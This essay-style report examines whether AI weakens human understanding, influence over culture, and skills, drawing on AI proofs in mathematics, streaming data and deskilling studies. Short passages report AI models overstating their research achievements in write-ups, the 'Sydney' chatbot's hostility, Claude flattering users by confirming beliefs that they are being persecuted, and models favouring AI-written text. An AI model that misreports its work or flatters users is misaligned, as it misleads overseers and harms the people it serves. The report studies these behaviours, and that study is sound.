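Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In a Lean proof, every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Readers therefore only need to trust the kernel and make sure that the statement at the end means what they think it means, without having to trust the author or follow 17 million lines.

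The formal statement of a theorem can easily be wrong. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes a definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. The proof assistant's kernel will accept a very short proof, which is valid but doesn't prove the intended theorem.

Volunteers ruled out this sort of problem within a day of the Riemann release, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already examined the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code and got identical output, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was the one in the library. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them come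 with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is sound.

Few AI results have had this much scrutiny. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, only about 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with any Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. The pseudonymous theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the blog's further warning that in around 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but expects a rushed one to do lasting damage.

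Proof checkers make it safer for people to lose understanding, because false results are less likely to pile up unnoticed. They also make that loss more likely, because nobody has to understand a proof before relying on it. But people still have to understand the *statement* being proved, such as the Riemann hypothesis. If they lose that too, they can't use a checker to find out whether a proof answers their question.

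### What people still did

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³. After decades without a substantially faster method for either problem, computer scientists hypothesized that neither exponent could be lowered, and used these hypotheses as evidence that many other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

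The new method won't make programs run any faster. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and the method has enormous overheads. The result is valuable for what it shows about which problems are hard and why, and people would learn little of that from a proof they couldn't follow.

Claude found the algorithm. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, then worked out how it succeeded, simplified it and applied it to many other problems. They left out some slightly faster algorithms they had generated with Claude, because these were much more complicated. Within weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different method and used it to refute a related hypothesis that Alman and Vassilevska Williams hadn't been able to settle.

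People had also supplied some of the ideas. Vassilevska Williams later gave two public Claude models the notes one of her students had made in 2023 on their failed attempts, and each model refuted both hypotheses in roughly an hour. Without the notes, neither completed the first stage in three tries. The experiment was small, and Anthropic's more powerful internal model had found the algorithm without the notes, but the result suggests that the researchers had been close.

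Something similar happened in late October, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic puzzle in logic grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), two researchers posted follow-up proofs within days, choosing simplicity over the strongest possible result. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a still more elementary refutation that appeared a month later.

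The human share can be much smaller than this. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) credits the result "almost entirely" to AI. It came out of a long chat with one model and was refined by another, both with minimal human input. Fischer still takes full responsibility for the paper, so at least one person is expected to be able to defend it.

### How the field reacted

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions. The programme committee has 99 members, so if three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to judge.

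STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* also says that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. People who write papers this way probably couldn't answer questions about them, and a conference is partly a place to ask questions. The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI.

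Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. AI can help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The committee could therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its authors couldn't explain it.

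A group of faculty theorists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 or later, along with any earlier works, and test how well the candidate understands them.

The mathematician Terence Tao had already suggested a stricter standard in August. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something people can share and gain insight from, which would disqualify Alpöge's. This seems to be mainly a dispute about the word "proof". The Riemann hypothesis is true whatever we call the 17 million lines, and mathematicians can now rely on it. But De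 Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted to know *why* it was true.

In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody understood the proof or could take responsibility for it, and that scientific power was now concentrated in AI companies. It called for democratic oversight of those companies. It also doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the Lean volunteers largely resolved that doubt the next day. They couldn't answer the complaint about power, because Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models and can decide which problems to attack and which outsiders see a proof first.

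The new rules address the second step of the argument, in which people stop learning a subject deeply because a machine will make the discoveries first. If jobs and prestige go to those who can explain a theorem, students still have a reason to study it. But the rules only influence who gets the jobs, and don't give a university a reason to employ mathematicians it no longer needs.

### Sciences without a proof checker

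A biologist can't run a program that certifies an experiment. Somebody has to judge whether the sample was contaminated, whether the measurements mean what the paper claims, and whether the question was worth asking. So in most of science, it is harder to trust a result without understanding it.

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. A scientist whose AI model predicts well may think she understands the phenomenon better than she does. Scientists in a field may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And people may treat AI as having no point of view, although its training data and designers gave it one. Messeri and Crockett compared the result to a farm with a single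 crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. They drew on research about how people think and did not measure AI's effects on science.

In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and co-authors used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by about 5% with the adoption of AI, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

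The gains may partly reflect who adopts new tools, since ambitious, well-funded scientists were probably publishing more anyway. The narrowing is more relevant here, because it fits the idea that AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data. A fall of 5% is modest, though, and the study mostly covers years when AI could analyse data but not conduct a project.

AI systems that try to conduct whole research projects have had mixed results outside mathematics. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. In a study published that July,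 Kirgis and co-authors gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Two projects and one training method are limited evidence, and models are improving so fast that neither test reliably predicts what they will be able to do in 2027. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. Readers without expertise might have believed those write-ups, and might also have accepted the two projects that the original researchers rejected. These fields still rely on experts to check results, as Lean does in mathematics, and a field that stopped training experts would have nothing to replace them with.

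### Could AI explain its own results?

The most hopeful evidence is that mathematicians are studying and explaining some of the many AI proofs that caused the alarm. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central claim about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes on his blog that Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By early November she had given two whiteboard talks on it and was preparing to give them again. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have also unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians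 crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof of the full hypothesis.

Part of the problem is bad writing, which AI can fix. According to a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer, Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written proof of the unique games conjecture and got one. The commenter wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

Tao also worries that AI might write too smoothly. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers know to slow down there. A polished AI text can make hard steps look as easy as routine ones, which makes it pleasant to read but difficult to learn from. One remedy is to redo some of the work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes how the mathematician Martin Hairer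 tries to break an AI's argument, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words.

No program can certify that an explanation has worked, and readers can think they understand it when they don't, but they can test their understanding by using it. Chan and colleagues developed a new method for 3SUM and used it to get a refutation, which is better evidence that the field has absorbed an idea than any number of satisfied readers.

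Time is a harder constraint. Tao describes a pipeline in which mathematicians verify a proof, write it up clearly, accept it and work it into textbooks, giving the theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. If AI speeds up only the discovery of proofs, unread ones will accumulate however well they are written. AI can also help with the later stages, but people still have to spend hours learning, and they have no more hours than before.

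People don't need to understand everything. Even before AI, few mathematicians could follow a research talk in a distant field, and the community managed because nearly every important result was understood by somebody. A few dozen experts per field might be enough to explain the main results and notice when research was going wrong. Keeping that many looks feasible, and there is little sign so far of people giving up on mathematics. In the next few years, experts are more likely to understand the results they care about most, months or years after AI produces them, and leave many others unread.

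That is an uncomfortable change for mathematicians, but it wouldn't by itself reduce society's influence much. It would matter more in research on AI itself, where results are harder to check and governments need advice from outside the companies they are trying to regulate. Even knowledgeable experts are a weak check on a company if they can understand its new model only with its permission and its own AI.

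## What happens to culture when AI makes most of it?

Which songs, jokes, religions and political ideas catch on depends on what millions of people enjoy, believe and repeat, so everyone has a little influence over culture without trying to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this influence too if AI came to create, spread and select most of culture, in which they include beliefs, values and everyday practices as well as art and media. Mathematicians can agree that a theorem doesn't count until somebody can explain it, but nobody makes such rules for culture.

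### Why harmful ideas had limits

The argument draws on a theory that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed in the 1980s, in which culture changes somewhat as species do. People invent variations on a recipe or a prayer, other people learn them, and some versions spread while others die out. This process, called cultural selection, doesn't necessarily favour what is good for people. A way of preserving meat spreads because it is useful, but chain letters also spread, by frightening people into copying them.

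Every idea has so far needed people to remember it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues infer that this limited how much harm an idea could do. A community with ruinous beliefs would lose out to its neighbours, and the beliefs would usually disappear with it. The Shakers, for example, were an American Christian sect that forbade sex even within marriage. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century, when they were still winning converts and taking in orphans, but only a handful remain.

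This limit still allowed much harm. For roughly a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet tightly enough to break the bones. Women with bound feet could still spin, marry and have children, so the custom never destroyed the communities that practised it. It died out in the twentieth century after reformers campaigned against it and parents promised one another not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Kulveit and colleagues count such deliberate efforts, along with education and criticism, as a second way people keep culture serving their interests.

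Some researchers reject the comparison with natural selection. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects that the comparison treats people as passive imitators, when they rework ideas as they think about them and pass on the altered version. The criticism is reasonable, but the limit on how much culture could harm people depended only on ideas needing living people to spread them. If human thinking shapes culture as much as the critics believe, replacing it with AI would change culture even more.

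### When AI carries the ideas

The printing press and the film camera changed how culture spread, but people still wrote the books and watched the films. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe how AI can take part in every stage of cultural evolution. A music generator adds new variants. A chatbot that explains Buddhism to a teenager transmits a tradition, perhaps with mistakes. A video site's recommendation system helps with selection by determining what most viewers see next. The effects could be good or bad. Chatbots might help revive dying languages, but they might also erode what is distinctive about the writing of small communities when they edit it.

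If AI systems could do all of this for one another, an idea could survive without human believers. If the Shakers had left an endowment to pay for AI preachers, the preachers could go on composing hymns and answering critics after the last Shaker had died. That would be harmless, but an ideology that welcomed human extinction could survive in the same way, whereas in the past it would have died with its followers.

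AI could also change which ideas spread, by favouring those that AI systems easily understand and reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that he should leave his wife. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

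*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which each generation of models alters the culture that the next one learns from. But Sydney spread in large part because people found it funny or alarming enough to publish. AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that it did little harm. Sydney shows that a personality nobody intended can persist through training data, but not that one could do so without a human audience.

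Finally, AI could speed up cultural change. A campaign might test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a day and keep the most persuasive. People took years to learn to distrust spam email, and they might not have that long to learn about the next trick. This is a danger even if AI never replaces the human audience, because the faster search is for what people can't resist.

### A thriving culture with little influence

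In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, human culture might flourish more than ever but have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists combine traditional methods with modern tools, and digital media connect distant communities, so in some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever. Yet they have little influence in the countries around them. Similarly, AI might produce most entertainment, news and teaching, while human artists work for small audiences or direct AI systems. Some might write mainly for the AI systems that recommend their work. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would obviously be bad, but people would find it much harder to steer their culture away from something harmful.

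The comparison describes the outcome well but is misleading about the cause. Indigenous cultures lost their influence because settlers took the land and governments sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages, not because settlers had better songs. This history suggests that cultural influence depends heavily on economic and political power, so people who kept that power might have less to fear from culture made by AI.

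In the absolute form, people could no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them. AI systems might spread ideologies that reduced people to resources in conflicts they couldn't understand, or produce material so compelling that it reliably overrode people's judgement.

### Songs that hardly anyone plays

AI could produce most of a culture without getting much of people's attention, and even the work that gets attention might not change how they think. Music streaming shows how large the gap between AI's share of production and its share of attention can be.

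In August 2025, about 20% of the songs uploaded each day to the French streaming service Deezer, nearly 30,000 tracks, were AI-generated, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported almost 75,000 a day by April 2026. By October, the number had risen to nearly 90,000, and AI tracks made up more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

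But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically upload songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. If about 85% of AI-track streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all Deezer streams.

This doesn't prove that people dislike AI music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, so most users never come across them. New songs also compete with all earlier recordings, and most new songs by people have very few listeners too. In a survey Deezer commissioned of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one.

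Many listeners object to AI music on principle. In the same survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter it out, and Deezer plans to let them do so before the end of 2026. But the low figures partly reflect one company's policy. A rival that owned its AI tracks would pay no royalties on them, so it would have a good reason to recommend them.

### Better stories that are more alike

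Much of AI's effect on culture may come through people who use it to help with their own work. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers received plot ideas from AI. According to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), the ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

Later research has mostly agreed. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Work by people with AI help was more creative than work by people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations. The diversity figure is much less certain because it comes from only six comparisons.

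In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested at which stages of writing a person makes a difference. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of an AI model at each stage. Other people rated the all-AI stories 5.10 for creativity on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the all-human ones 4.35. But AI stories written from the same prompt were more alike, scoring 0.19 on a measure of how much they differed, compared with 0.53 for the human ones. Two of the AI stories, for example, were about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Human revisers often cut or changed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly reworded what was there.

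When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the final stories scored 0.36 for diversity and were about as creative as the all-AI ones. When a person only reviewed the AI's drafts, diversity was 0.21, hardly higher than with no person involved. This is evidence against the idea that people could keep shaping culture by approving or criticising what AI produces. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

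Incentives also affect how varied AI-assisted writing is. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran one trial in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 wrote advertisements for a camera. On most measures, texts by people with access to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini were more alike than texts by people who wrote alone, even though the first group's substantial edits to the AI's drafts had recovered much of the lost variety. Rewarding originality instead of quality recovered some more of it, though this effect was clear only in the larger trial.

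A novelist whose career depends on standing out has a stronger reason to be original than a volunteer hoping for a small bonus, so the problem may be smaller among professionals than in these experiments. But participants with more experience with AI relied on its suggestions more, so practice using AI may not help.

People might freely choose to write similar stories, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean they have less influence over culture. Variety still matters because people can reject a bad idea more easily when they know of an alternative.

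### Picking up AI's habits

People can also absorb things from AI without deciding to. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", unusually often, so their influence can be traced. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched for these words in 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only unscripted conversation so that speakers weren't reading out AI-written text. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by tracking other words whose use had previously followed the same pattern.

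Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected. The increase was smaller in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed none. The word later became less common than expected, after people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI and newer models had become available. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than expected.

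Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People pick up words from one another in the same way, and a preference for "mug" hardly matters. But hundreds of millions of people use one company's model, and they might pick up opinions from it as well as words. People may have stopped using "delve" once they noticed where it came from, which is mildly reassuring, but an opinion is harder to trace to its source.

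AI companions could have more influence than a chatbot in a guessing game. Kulveit and colleagues point out that patience and affection are scarce among people, whereas AI can supply both without limit. They noted in 2025 that a growing number of people already described AI models as close friends. Human friends give different advice because they have led different lives, but millions of people could take advice from the same few models.

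### Writing for a machine reader

AI systems are also starting to make choices on people's behalf, and their preferences differ from ours. In 2025, Walter Laurito and co-authors, including Kulveit, gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed more than 21,000 of these choices. Each of the five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. Żatuchin found no sign that a model favoured its own writing over that of other models; they all seemed to favour AI-written text in general.

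These were fairly old models, and many of their choices depended on which description came first. But *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found a similar bias in models evaluating job applications, which preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent ones written by humans. The bias was stronger in larger models.

If employers and shoppers let AI choose for them, applicants and sellers will do better by letting AI write for them. AI-written text would then spread even if every human reader liked it less. This is better evidence than Sydney that AI could change what spreads in a culture, although people still decide whether to let AI choose.

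### Would people's money keep culture on their side?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts much of the argument about selection. He agrees that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint would disappear if nobody needed their work. But he expects people to have far more money than AI systems, so they would still decide which culture succeeds, even if AI produced nearly all of it. He thinks few would pay for an ideology that advocated their deaths. He also expects that people exploited by AI would visibly lose status and wealth, and that others would copy those who were flourishing instead.

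Something like this happened with smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, shortly after the government's first major report on its dangers, and only around a tenth do now. But the decline took more than half a century, and taxes and advertising restrictions helped.

Davidson concedes that apps such as TikTok already exploit people's weaknesses. Such apps also cast doubt on the idea that consumers' choices show what they want. In a 2023 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors found that American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. Yet they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. Many students apparently used TikTok mainly because others did, so they needed to quit together, and having more money wouldn't have changed that.

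Copying those who flourish could also become less effective once nobody works. Today someone who can't stop scrolling may lose a job, which is a warning to others. In the future Davidson describes, there are no jobs to lose, and AI systems can invest people's savings for them. A property owner who spent all day in a virtual world would have few expenses and might end up richer than a neighbour who travelled and raised a family. Wealth would no longer be a sign of living well, though friends might still notice something was wrong.

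Davidson's reply is therefore convincing about ideologies that openly threaten people, at least while people have money, but much less convincing about pleasant habits that slowly leave them worse off.

### What chess can tell us about art

Computers have been better than people at chess since the late 1990s, but human chess is more popular than ever. This is good evidence that people can keep caring about human achievement after machines have surpassed it.

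However, chess is a contest. Organisers forbid players to use computers during a game, and fans would feel cheated if a champion broke this rule. A novelist who uses AI breaks no rule, and people who put on music while cooking may not care who made it. Chess is therefore a better guide to concerts and sport than to background music, advertising or television.

Machines have gained a lot of influence even in chess. Grandmasters prepare their openings with computers, and commentators check a computer's evaluation to see who is winning. This has improved human play. Play also improved in the board game Go. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the quality of professionals' moves barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after the AI system AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and found others that neither people nor AlphaGo had played before.

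*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) found that such gains can persist after the machines are gone. In an experiment with five successive generations of participants, some groups included machines only in the first generation. Later generations in those groups kept using a strategy the machines had discovered, because it was easy to learn and teach.

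In chess, Go and laboratory puzzles, people can tell whether a machine's idea is an improvement by checking whether it wins more games or earns more points. A new style of painting or a new moral belief has no such score, so people judge it by their existing tastes and values, which they may have partly learned from AI.

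## Does relying on AI weaken people's skills and judgement?

People need skill and judgement to tell whether an AI system's work is any good, and relying on the system might weaken both. A doctor might forget how to read a scan without help, and a student might never learn to write a program. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may be handing over a decision that depends on what she values.

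### Why losing a skill needn't matter

Few sailors can now find their position from the stars, because GPS is easier and more accurate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people. Sailors can still go where they want, and they get there more reliably. The loss would matter if people needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

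It also helps that a sailor soon finds out if GPS is wrong, because the harbour isn't where GPS shows it. Someone who can't understand a contract has no similar way to notice that an AI summary has left out a clause. The skills most worth keeping may therefore be the ones people use to check AI. Navigating by the stars would still be useful if the satellites failed, but losing that skill is a problem for emergencies and doesn't reduce a sailor's everyday influence.

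### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics where doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas without it. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did with the system off.

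Each of these doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten how within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and feel less responsible when it is off.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies in the later period, less than they had found without it before. This difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if there were fewer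 adenomas to find. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also considers differences between the patients a major concern.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The rate for the six experienced doctors hardly changed, from 28.3% at the start to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

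The Norwegian trial didn't exactly replicate the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, and may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal.

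Even if doctors do lose some skill by relying on AI, patients might be better off overall, as sailors were with GPS. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. The benefit would be smaller if the doctors also became less able to notice what the AI had missed.

### Learning less with AI's help

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised trials. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI. The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools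 hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything scored 39% on average, while seven who only asked it to explain concepts scored 65%. But they chose these approaches themselves, and such small groups could differ for many other reasons. Participants also chose whether to ask an AI for help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. Those who had asked later got 3.42 answers right per minute on their own,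 compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but people who struggle may be more likely to ask.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, so it doesn't show what either group remembered a month later. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the next pilot, after an explicit warning.

The broadest survey of such research is Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. Of 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when it produced work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In some American studies the gains lasted between three days and a week, but the survey found no evidence on whether they last much longer.

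One study in the review, by Rismanchian and co-authors, compared written problems with graph-based problems on a maths practice website. Students can easily paste the written problems into a chatbot, but not the graph ones. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the written problems than the graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on written problems relative to graph ones.

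*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes other trials, whose results point in different directions. In a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, those who practised with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did not do detectably worse in the exam. Among 211 American college students, access to AI raised later scores, measured without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. In a trial with 120 Brazilian undergraduates, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

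Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across a whole population. AI companies can see what millions of people ask for, but not what those people can do without AI. The trials measure this but are small.

Competitive programming partly avoids the problem, because contests keep measuring people's skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of the contest website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. It reports that signs of heavy AI use predicted smaller gains in skill among people who used AI instead of practising, but not among those who used it to help them practise. The study also examined entry to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The qualifying rounds appear to admit people who practise with AI and exclude those who let it replace practice. Like STOC's requirement that authors explain their papers,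 tests without AI give people a reason to learn.

### Asking AI what to think

In the largest study of judgement, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

Sharma and colleagues use "disempowered" in a more personal sense than that paper does. A person is disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might distort her value judgement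 by pressuring her to put economic needs first. Or her action might be distorted if she asks the chatbot to write her public comment and then sends it even though it doesn't express her position.

An AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest for their *potential* to cause each kind of distortion, from none to severe. These ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, though on a four-level scale that isn't a demanding test.

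Severe potential for distortion was rare. The rate was 0.076% for distorted beliefs, or about one conversation in 1,300, and lower for value judgements and actions. At the rate for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The risk was much higher in conversations about personal matters than in those about technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

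Claude distorted beliefs more often by flattering users with agreement than by inventing things, which it seldom did. For example, it confirmed users' beliefs that colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Other users asked it to judge whether a partner was abusive. Some had it write their romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, and even choose the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying.

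Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for harm to the position of a doctor, who could do a patient great harm but usually doesn't. They mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they could identify actual harm only when users mentioned it in the same conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, of having taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases of distorted value judgements. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. But the researchers also didn't compare Claude with other sources of advice, such as friends, horoscopes or internet forums, which might also tell someone to leave her husband.

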